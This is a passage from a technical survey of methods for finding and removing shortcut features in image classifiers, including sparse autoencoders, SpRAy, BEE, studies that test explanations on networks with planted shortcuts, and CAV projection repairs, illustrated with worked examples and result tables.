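$$s_k^{\text{fix}}(x) = s_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}.$$

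If the graffiti component adds 4 to the "freight car" score, SpuFix subtracts 4. If the component lowers the score, SpuFix leaves the score unchanged. SpuFix requires no retraining, and the only labels it uses beyond the class labels are the judgements about components.

To transfer the repair to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for a matching direction in that network's own contribution vectors $\tilde c(x)$. They choose the direction along which the class's training images $x_i$ vary most closely with the original $\alpha_l$:

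$$b_l \;\propto\; \sum_i \big(\tilde c(x_i)-\bar{\tilde c}\,\big)\,\alpha_l(x_i).$$

They then remove positive contributions along $b_l$. This gave the following results.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | Mean AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% → 81.1% | 0.850 → 0.859 |
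| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% → 85.9% | 0.917 → 0.925 |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

The improvement is large in the network where the researchers found the components and mostly small in other networks. Stronger networks have less room to improve, and a matched direction only approximates the original. Still, the repair barely reduces accuracy.

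The researchers used the values $\alpha_l$ both to select the test images and to determine the repair, so the test could overstate SpuFix's benefit. As a check, they collected 30 more images of bird feeders, canal buildings and US flags without using any model to filter them. The robust network predicted the class associated with the shortcut on 21 of them before the repair and on 7 afterwards. The sample is small, but it suggests that the benefit is real.

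### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than neurons. A network might represent many more properties than it has neurons, with only a few present in any one image. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these properties by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard form. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into feature amounts $f$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation $\hat a$:

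$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present in a positive amount. Each column $v_j$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature direction, and the reconstruction is the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of all $f_j v_j$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

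$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_j |f_j|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}} .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. Minimising it alone would preserve the information but wouldn't limit how many features each image needed. The second term is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature amounts, which pushes most amounts to zero. Suppose the activation vector is $(3, 4)$. The SAE could reconstruct it exactly from two features along the axes, in amounts 3 and 4, with a penalty of $7\lambda$. It could also reconstruct it exactly from 5 units of one feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, provided such vectors are common enough to justify including it in the dictionary. The constant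 $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. If it is too small, each image uses many features and they are hard to interpret. If it is too large, the reconstruction loses information.

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on ImageNet activations from layer 11 of a CLIP vision transformer, 32 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Training needs no labels, but somebody then has to name each feature by looking at the images that activate it. At the pace of the principal component study, ten units in 45 seconds, going through all the features would take about 31 hours. The person would still have to decide for which classes each feature is a shortcut. In practice, researchers inspect only the features that are active on patches of interest.

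It is easy to mislabel a feature. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Brazilian landmarks, flags and pavement patterns, and searched for its equivalent in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels or captions. One DINOv2 feature responded to their Brazilian pictures, but they rejected it because the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. If they had checked only the Brazilian pictures, they would have mistaken it for a Brazil feature.

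### Testing a feature by changing it

After layer 11 the activations still pass through another layer, which means that a feature's effect on the class score is no longer a simple product. Stevens and colleagues measure it by experiment:

1. Encode the activations $a$ as $f$ and reconstruct them as $\hat a$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = a-\hat a$.
3. Change one or more feature amounts, giving $f'$.
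4. Decode $f'$ to get $\hat a'$.
5. Add the error back, so that the new activations are $a' = \hat a' + e$.
6. Run the rest of the model on $a$ and on $a'$, and compare the outputs.

Adding the error back ensures that the output changes only because of the edit. Substituting the definitions gives

$$a' = a + W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f),$$

so the activations stay exactly the same if $f' = f$, and setting a single feature $j$ to zero just subtracts $f_jv_j$. Without this correction, everything that the SAE fails to reconstruct would vanish too, and could change the answer.

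In one example, CLIP labeled a photograph "blue jay", and the most prominent feature on the bird's wing corresponded to blue feathers. When the researchers reduced that feature, the label changed to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. In another example, they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 across a beach scene. A classifier that labels each part of the image then changed its labels for the sandy areas from "sand" to "earth, ground" and "water", while its other labels barely changed.

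Such experiments can rule out features that are present in the activations but have no effect on the model's answer, which looking at top images cannot do. They don't establish that a feature is a shortcut. A person still has to judge that, since some features that affect the answer are legitimate, such as blue feathers for recognising a blue jay. The evidence also consists of selected examples, found by hand through an interactive tool, with no count of how often the edits had the expected effect.

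*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later added more systematic evidence. The researchers hand-annotated 6,600 SAE features from all layers of three vision transformers. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like vanishing points or the space between two objects.

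The same researchers worked backwards from the class score to trace which features led to a prediction. They tested seven ImageNet classes with shortcuts that Neuhaus and colleagues had reported, using one image per class that contained the shortcut. The shortcut was among the top features each time. For "freight car", the final feature drew on graffiti, containers and wheels, and switching off the spurious features achieved most of SpuFix's improvement on the same test. This confirms that SAE features can represent known shortcuts, but it does not estimate the rate of false alarms, since the researchers knew what to look for.

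### Concepts read from the class weights

In the methods above, a person has to name each unit, whereas *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) starts from names. Its method, BEE, uses a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a fire truck lies near the words "fire truck". BEE keeps the model fixed and adds a linear classifier, whose weights for each class start out as the embedding of the class name. Training shifts these weights towards anything that helps classify the training images, including shortcuts. If most fire trucks appear with firefighters, the "fire truck" weights may move towards the embedding of "firemen".

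A captioning model describes the training images, and a program extracts key phrases from the captions. A language model and WordNet, a database of word relations, remove phrases that name a class or are closely related to one. BEE scores each remaining concept $i$ for class $k$ by

$$s_{k,i} = w_k\cdot m_i - \min_{k'} w_{k'}\cdot m_i ,$$

where $m_i$ is the embedding of the concept and $w_k$ are the class weights after training. The subtraction is meant to discount concepts that resemble every class. BEE then sorts the scores, draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest, and keeps the concepts before the point where the curve falls farthest below the line.

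Unlike methods that start from a model's errors, BEE needs no images that break the correlation and no human judgement to produce its list. Preparation for ImageNet takes about 12 hours of computing, and each further model takes about two minutes. BEE relies on the language model to determine what counts as a shortcut, and the language model's mistakes lead to false alarms. On Waterbirds, the list included sensible backgrounds such as "forest", "bamboo" and "lake", but also "flying", which describes the bird. For non-blond people in CelebA, it included "man", the known shortcut, and "dark", which may refer to their hair.

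The formula can produce another false alarm because it uses only the final weights, not the change from their starting point. "Firemen" was probably close to "fire truck" before any training, so a high score might reflect how the original model represented the words. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that BEE does not separate the original model's influence from that of the training data, although they argue that the training data matter more.

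Three of the ImageNet shortcuts were tested on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The test used 1,000 generated images for each prompt, checked by hand.

| Animal | Added cue | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Answer suggested by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
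| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

In the peafowl test, nearly every picture moved to the one class that BEE had predicted. With the Bernese mountain dog, fewer than half of the new errors were "American lobster", so the mere presence of a plate of food probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Other ImageNet classifiers also misclassified peafowl pictured with firemen, but at very different rates. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of those peafowl and a Swin-B transformer 81.5%. The three cases show how severe a learned shortcut can be, but not what share of BEE's full list is correct.

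A training experiment better indicates whether the ranking is informative. Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups from Waterbirds, so that the background always matched the bird, and penalised the classifier whenever a listed concept was closer to one class's weights than to the other's. Worst-group accuracy was 43.2% with standard training, 46.6% with a penalty on random concepts that had passed the filter, and 57.9% with a penalty on BEE's concepts. The list made almost no difference on CelebA, where the corresponding figures were 9.6%, 9.4% and 10.4%.

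## Whether these methods reveal shortcuts nobody was looking for

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the classifier's answers change. This is *confirming* a shortcut, whereas *discovering* one means finding out that the tag matters when nobody suspected it.

Many published successes confirmed shortcuts that were already known, including SpRAy's recovery of the copyright tag and the tracing of seven ImageNet shortcuts with SAE features. The padded border in the aeroplane pictures was a new discovery, but one discovery doesn't show how many other shortcuts the method missed. Measuring that requires testing the method on networks with shortcuts that the experimenter knows about but the person using the method does not.

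### Networks with planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added an artificial signal to the training images of a single class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

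To make sure that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the chosen class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal} \;\big|\; \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it}\big).$$

They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. I will call the spurious networks *contaminated* and the normal ones *clean*.

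They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heat maps** from four methods that use gradients, which measure how strongly the class score responds to small changes in each pixel.
- **Concept tests** with a method called TCAV. The user supplies images that show a chosen concept, a linear classifier finds the corresponding direction in the activations, and TCAV measures how sensitive the class score is to movement along it.
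- **Rankings of training images** by their estimated influence on the network's answer for a test image.

They measured the visual similarity between pairs of heat maps with an index that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the planted signal. The ranges in the table cover all three tasks. Guided backpropagation, one of the four methods, is shown separately because it behaved differently.

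| Maps compared | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated network on images with the signal, against the ideal map | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Contaminated against clean network, on images without the signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Contaminated against clean network, on images with the signal | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

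Adebayo and colleagues call these the known spurious signal detection measure, the cause-for-concern measure and the false alarm measure.

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

A user who knows about the tag and looks at tagged images will usually see it highlighted. This is poor evidence that the network uses the tag, because the tag is also highlighted for clean networks, which ignored it. Their maps for tagged images had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map. With the plain gradient method on dog breeds, the clean network's map was closer to the ideal one (0.76) than the contaminated network's was (0.71).

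Guided backpropagation highlighted a known tag better than the other methods did, but it also gave more false alarms than most. Its maps hardly depend on the weights in the later layers, so it may simply trace whatever stands out in the picture.

Blur was much harder to detect, even for a user who knew about it, which is consistent with the trouble heat maps have with shortcuts that are not distinct objects. The numbers are uncertain, however, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with the ideal map on the bone-age task, and the paper does not explain the difference.

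The cause-for-concern measure applies to a user who doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images. High similarity would mean that the contaminated network's maps look normal, so they wouldn't warn the user. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but by their own scale only guided backpropagation produced maps that were even moderately similar. The other three methods produced noticeably different maps for the two networks. Those differences don't necessarily help the user, since maps from two clean networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much. Without that comparison, the similarity scores don't establish that the maps are useless.

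Concept tests gave fewer false alarms, but TCAV can test only for concepts the user thinks to supply. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but struggled with blur even then. When they supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the contaminated and clean networks did not differ significantly.

One way around this is to cut images into segments automatically and use the segments as concepts. The researchers tried several segmentation algorithms. These isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for stripes and blur.

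Rankings of training images have a similar limitation. When the test image has a tag, a contaminated network's top-ranked training images include more tagged ones, which helps someone who is looking for tags. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, a common quality check, also goes up, so a user who relied on that check would trust the contaminated network more.

### The user study

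Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, training-image rankings, or only the classifier's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were as follows.

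| Explanation | Clean network, not told | Contaminated network, not told | Clean network, told | Contaminated network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the contaminated network, and only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the methods fail to reveal shortcuts nobody was looking for, because it measures what people decide.

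However, the explanations had some effect. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the contaminated network a median rating of 3, down from 4, while the clean one stayed at 4. They may have noticed that something was wrong without being confident enough to reject the network. Training-image rankings led to a median of 3 for both networks, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general. The medians are also coarse, and informed participants who saw only predictions rated the contaminated network higher than the clean one.

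The study did not test LRP, SpRAy's grouping of many maps, or sparse autoencoders, so its negative result does not automatically extend to them.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They constructed an "ideal" explainer, whose heat maps reveal the shortcut wherever possible, and a random one, whose maps are noise. The cause-for-concern measure barely distinguished the two, at 0.991 for the ideal explainer and 0.996 for the random one.

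Their alternative replaces the human user with a second network, a detector that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a contaminated or a clean network. They used two collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. The procedure for each signal was:

1. Train 100 contaminated and 100 clean networks from different random starts.
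2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind and train the detector on them.
3. Test the detector on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 of each kind.

The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance. The name comes from information theory. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of explanations from contaminated and clean networks, a perfect detector's average loss in bits would be

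$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_0, P_1),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Real detectors were often not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy.

The detector did better than chance with every explanation method tested. On dSprites, it was right for 72–83% of heat maps, 80–89% of training-image rankings and 71–74% of concept explanations, depending on the signal. On 3dshapes, the ranges were 99–100%, 68–87% and 57–72%. Heat maps contained information even about the noise, which has no specific location.

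The detector also often worked on images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class that never carried it in training. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of such images, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the heat maps that a person could use.

These results are compatible with the user study, because the information can be there without people being able to see it. But the detector did not discover an unknown shortcut. It learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which had the same shortcut it later had to detect. It might also have picked up some side effect of training on altered images. To use it on a hospital's classifier, someone would first need to know which shortcut to plant in the training examples. If a detector learned from squares and stripes and then recognised networks that rely on noise, that would be much better evidence that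 it can discover unknown shortcuts.

### How well SpRAy recovers a known shortcut

SpRAy sorts heat maps without group labels, so it should be better suited to finding unknown shortcuts. Delzer and Bender tested how well its clusters match the true values of a shortcut. They made two versions of most datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual shortcut value. In the asymmetric version, one class was skewed and the other was split evenly.

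Their easiest dataset, Squares, consists of small artificial images in which the brightness of a red square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the shortcut. The table shows how many images had the right shortcut value in the least and most accurate of SpRAy's groups.

| Dataset and shortcut | Least accurate group | Most accurate group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 81.8% | 100% |
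| Squares, background brightness (asymmetric) | 98.4% | 100% |
| Smiling faces, watermark strength (symmetric) | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| Camelyon17, colour cast (asymmetric) | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Follicles, size | 63.4% | 96.5% |
| Hair colour, gender (both versions) | No usable labels | No usable labels |

The labels for Squares were nearly perfect. Even the 81.8% comes from two errors in a group of 11.

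Among the 500 faces that were not smiling, 10 had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces into that group, and 6 of them (20%) belonged there. These labels are very poor for a repair, but the cluster might still be a useful hint for somebody looking for unknown shortcuts, because bold watermarks are ten times as common in it as in the whole class. Delzer and Bender had expected better, given that SpRAy's best-known demonstration involved a copyright tag. They suggest that the continuous range of watermark strengths and the tiny minority groups made the task harder.

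The figures also depend on a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They tried different network layers, plotting methods and settings, and the best choice varied. For Squares, a middle layer separated the groups better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed late layers. One plotting method often split the majority group into several clusters, which could easily mislead a user who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

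The researchers testing SpRAy knew throughout what the shortcut was, so they could recognise a good result. They doubt that a user without this knowledge could reproduce their results. The experiment therefore measures how well SpRAy can label a known shortcut under favourable guidance, and discovering an unknown one is probably harder.

### When SpRAy finds a different pattern

In two cases, SpRAy grouped images by a feature that Delzer and Bender had not planned. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across part of them. In the symmetric version, the bar happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue, and SpRAy separated those images instead of the ones with an unusual colour cast. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

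Delzer and Bender treat both cases as failures, which is reasonable if the aim is to recover group labels for the planned shortcut. But the black bar is the kind of feature SpRAy should find when it is used to look for unsuspected shortcuts. The bar predicted the class perfectly whenever it was present, and the researchers had introduced it by accident when they selected the images.

The network may not have used the black bar. The bar covers tissue, so it may change the heat map even for a network that ignores it. Delzer and Bender had no group labels for either pattern and did not investigate them. A simple check, based on the spurious score, would be to add the bar to images of cancerous tissue and count how many the network then classifies as healthy. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the aeroplane border shortcut in a similar way. Until someone runs such a test, the black bar and the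 background colours are only candidate shortcuts.

A developer who finds one shortcut by accident can also miss a more important one. When images were grouped by colour cast, the network trained on this version of Camelyon17 had only 9.2% accuracy on its worst group. A developer who removed the black bar and stopped looking could have left most of the problem unfixed.

### Feature dictionaries and language models

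A blind test of discovery would give analysts some networks with planted shortcuts and some without, and would not tell them what to look for. It would then count the planted shortcuts they found and the false ones they reported. None of the following studies from 2025 and 2026 reports such a test.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and suggest using them to find spurious correlations in existing predictive models. An SAE builds its dictionary without being given a list of concepts, but a person still has to identify which of its features are shortcuts.

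There is some evidence that SAE dictionaries are useful. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether SAEs recover known visual concepts without seeing their labels. On annotated scenes, they outperformed k-means, principal component analysis and another standard method on almost all measures. On ecological images, they recovered parts of animals' anatomy. The study, which calls this "controlled rediscovery", did not involve shortcuts.

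The examples that do involve shortcuts offer weaker evidence. *BlueGlass* (2025) inspected SAE features in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in images, and found one that responds strongly to hands. The paper calls this an apparent spurious correlation, but a feature for hands may be legitimate in an object detector. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a way to find shortcuts automatically from the connections between concepts inside a vision transformer. The method looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased setting. The paper's two examples are "freight car" and "hummingbird", whose shortcuts were already well known.

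Language models can also suggest what to test. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer questions about images. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes 32 cues, which are things that often appear with the object. An object detector then ranks images by how clearly they show each cue that remains after filtering. The researchers compare the model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked images and keep the cue with the largest difference. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of the images with the chosen cue and 67.6% of those without it.

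This way, a person doesn't have to think of every cue, and comparing the answers directly measures a cue's association with errors. In 93% of the COCO images they checked, people also agreed with the object detector about whether a cue was present. But the search covers only things that GPT-4 associates with the object and a detector can locate. The filter deliberately removes cues such as "sunlight", and would probably also remove blur or a colour cast. Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for precision, not completeness, so the model may still rely on a strong cue for an object when SpurLens finds none.

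## Removing a shortcut direction from a trained network

A developer who has found a shortcut can usually collect images with and without it. Several repair methods use these images to estimate the shortcut's feature direction, then alter the network so that changes along that direction no longer affect its prediction. These methods work well only if the estimate is accurate and the network doesn't use the same direction for anything else.

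### Estimating the direction

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is an estimate of a feature direction from examples with and without a chosen property. The usual method, also used in TCAV, is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take its weight vector as the direction. Anders and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets.

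*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the classifier's weights to repair the network. The weights give the combination of activations that best predicts whether the property is present. Repairing the network requires knowing how the activations change when the property appears, which can be quite different.

Suppose a watermark raises the first of two activations by 1, so that its true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that the brightness of the picture raises or lowers both activations together by large amounts. The first activation alone is then a poor guide to the watermark, but subtracting the second from it cancels the brightness. The classifier therefore prefers weights close to (1, −1), which are 45 degrees off. Pahde and colleagues derive the general result for two dimensions. If the unrelated variation has variance 1 along the direction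 $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$, plus a variance of $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the least noisy weight vector of the form $(1, w_2)$ has

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this gives $w_2 = -0.83$.

Their alternative reverses the regression and predicts the activations $a$ from the property. If $t$ is 1 for images with the property and 0 for the others, the solution is a covariance, which simplifies to a difference of averages:

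$$v \;\propto\; \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)} = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}} .$$

In the watermark example, the brightness averages out and leaves (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues call this difference of averages a *pattern-CAV* and the classifier's weight vector a *filter-CAV*. The pattern-CAV has no settings to tune and works better when activations are on different scales. If one activation becomes ten times larger, its entry in the pattern-CAV correctly grows tenfold, but its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth.

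To test the pattern-CAV and the filter-CAV, Pahde and colleagues planted shortcuts in images, such as timestamps on skin-lesion photographs. They recorded how each image's activations changed and measured the cosine similarity between that change and each CAV, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true change in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, on all three datasets. The filter-CAV better separated images with and without the property, so they still recommend it for detecting whether a property is present.

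*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) reports results for another network, a ResNet-18. For a green box added to pictures of synthetic birds, the average similarity to the ground truth was 0.563 for the pattern-CAV and 0.042 for the filter-CAV. For light reflections on skin lesions, it was 0.469 and 0.328. Using pairs of pictures that differed only in the shortcut raised the pattern-CAV's similarity to 0.824 for the box and 0.617 for the reflections. These last two figures are biased upward, because the pattern-CAV is then an average of the same kind of change that serves as the ground truth. They are still well below 1 because the change differs from picture to picture. For instance, a green box that covers the beak also removes the beak from the activations.

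The difference of averages can mix class information into a shortcut direction, because unrelated variation averages out only if it is independent of the property, and a shortcut is by definition correlated with the class. For example, each Waterbirds image can be described by two numbers, (bird, background), with 1 for a waterbird or water and −1 for a landbird or land. With the group sizes of the training set, the water images average (0.70, 1) and the land images average (−0.97, −1). Their difference, scaled to length 1, is (0.64, 0.77) instead of (0, 1), so almost half of the estimated background direction represents the bird. A linear classifier would find (0, 1) in this idealised case, because the background number alone separates the two sets perfectly.

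Comparing images within a single class avoids the problem. Subtracting landbirds on land from landbirds on water gives exactly (0, 1). Anders and colleagues select their examples this way, but it requires knowing each example's class and shortcut value.

### Projecting the direction out

Anders and colleagues' *Projective Class Artifact Compensation* (P-ClArC) inserts one extra step after the chosen layer and leaves all the trained weights alone. If $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is a reference point, the step replaces the activations $a$ by

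$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z .$$

The product $v^\top a$ is the amount of the shortcut in the image, and $vv^\top a$ is the part of the activations that lies along $v$. Multiplying by $I - vv^\top$ subtracts that part and keeps everything perpendicular to it. The second term puts back the reference's amount, so every image ends up with the same amount of the shortcut. When a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ comes next, the step is equivalent to changing them to

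$$w' = w - (w\cdot v)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (w\cdot v)(v\cdot z).$$

Suppose a network's activations are the (bird, background) numbers, and it has learned the score bird + 2·background, where a positive score means "waterbird". A landbird on water, (−1, 1), scores −1 + 2 = +1, so the network misclassifies it. Projecting out the true background direction, (0, 1), with reference 0 changes the activations to (−1, 0) and the score to −1, which correctly means "landbird". The table gives the scores for all four groups and two ways the repair can fail.

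| Image | Activations | No repair | Direction (0, 1), reference 0 | Direction (0.6, 0.8), reference 0 | Direction (0, 1), reference −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | +0.08 | −3 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | +1 | −1 | +0.56 | −3 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 | +1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | +3 | +1 | −0.08 | −1 |

The direction (0.6, 0.8) is close to the one that a careless difference of averages gives on Waterbirds. The landbird on water has 0.2 units along it, and subtracting them leaves (−1.12, 0.84), which still scores +0.56, so the network still classifies it as a waterbird. Removing the direction changes the weights from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), so a waterbird's shape now counts against "waterbird". The network now gets all four groups wrong, whereas the original got two right.

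In the last column, the direction is perfect and the reference causes the failure. Every image now has the land value of −1, so every waterbird scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the network classifies every image as a landbird. P-ClArC would normally use this reference if water were the shortcut, since Anders and colleagues set $z$ to the average of the images without the shortcut. This works for a watermark, because images without one are ordinary images, and the repair should leave the network's output for them unchanged. But a land background already biases the network's scores towards "landbird", so the average of the land images is a poor reference. Anders and colleagues mention the average over images with and without the shortcut as an alternative.

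Both failures can be repaired in this small example because the birds are still separable after the projection. Adding 2 to the constant fixes the last column, and reversing the sign of the score fixes the one before it. Either repair means retuning the last layer, which takes labelled data.

### How well the projection worked in practice

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on a VGG16 trained on ISIC skin lesion images, where coloured patches served as a shortcut for a benign type of mole. Adding the patch direction to the activations of all images at an early layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96.

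This test is nearly circular. The projection removes whatever lies along $v$, so it will undo an addition along $v$ even if $v$ has nothing to do with patches. At the input layer, the estimated direction was evidently not specific to the mole class, yet the projection still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 back to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and drew heat maps of the CAV classifier to see which pixels it relied on. At a later layer, these maps highlighted the patches precisely, which is better evidence that the direction corresponded to the patches.

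The best layer for the projection depended on the shortcut. The projection was more precise at an early layer for a grey border or the outline of a laptop lid, which occupy the same pixels in every picture, but worked better at a later layer for mannequin heads and bare upper bodies, which vary in position and pose.

Two of their cases show how a CAV can pick up more than its intended property. In one, the ImageNet pictures of stoles that have rounded corners all show the same person in the same blue stole. At the later layer, the projection mostly reduced the importance of the stole and even increased that of the corners.

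In the other case, a network predicts gender from faces and uses shirt collars as a sign of "male". Anders and colleagues computed the direction from pictures of men with and without collars. The projection reduced the network's reliance on collars in pictures of men, but also on uncovered ears, which often appear with collars. It did not reliably reduce the collar's importance in pictures of women wearing collars. Comparing images within one class keeps the class itself out of the direction, but the correction may not work on the other class.

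### Adding the shortcut instead

*Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation* (A-ClArC), from the same paper, adds the shortcut to every image during further training, because a classifier can't use a property that all images share to tell classes apart. When it works on activations, it uses the same formula as P-ClArC, except that $z$ is the average of the images that have the shortcut. The layers up to the altered activations stay fixed, and the later ones continue training. In the worked example, every image would have a background value of 1, so only the bird number could still predict the class.

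Anders and colleagues altered a random 20% to 50% of the images. For rare shortcuts, this nearly breaks the correlation. If a watermark appears in 20% of one class and nowhere else, adding it to a random half of all images puts it in 60% of that class and 50% of the others. On Waterbirds, the same method would leave much more of the correlation intact. Giving a random half of the images a water background would put 97.5% of the waterbirds and 52.5% of the landbirds on water. Altering all images, or choosing the share separately for each class, would avoid this problem.

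The clearest successes involved shortcuts that the researchers could add directly to the pixels. They trained networks on handwritten digits in which 20% of one class had a distinctive colour. Some networks had an accuracy of about 10% when every test digit had that colour. After further training with the colour spread across all classes, their accuracy on the coloured digits rose to around 99%, about the same as on ordinary digits.

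A-ClArC had mixed results on ImageNet. When jigsaw-piece outlines were added to every validation picture, accuracy collapsed with ordinary further training but recovered to about 50% with A-ClArC. The method also clearly improved accuracy for Chinese characters on cartons, but barely did for a watermark on garbage trucks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

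Unlike P-ClArC, this method lets the network adjust its weights and learn to rely on other features, at the cost of further training. (RR-ClArC, a later relative, also retrains the network, but penalises sensitivity to $v$ instead of altering the activations.)

### Acting only when the shortcut is present

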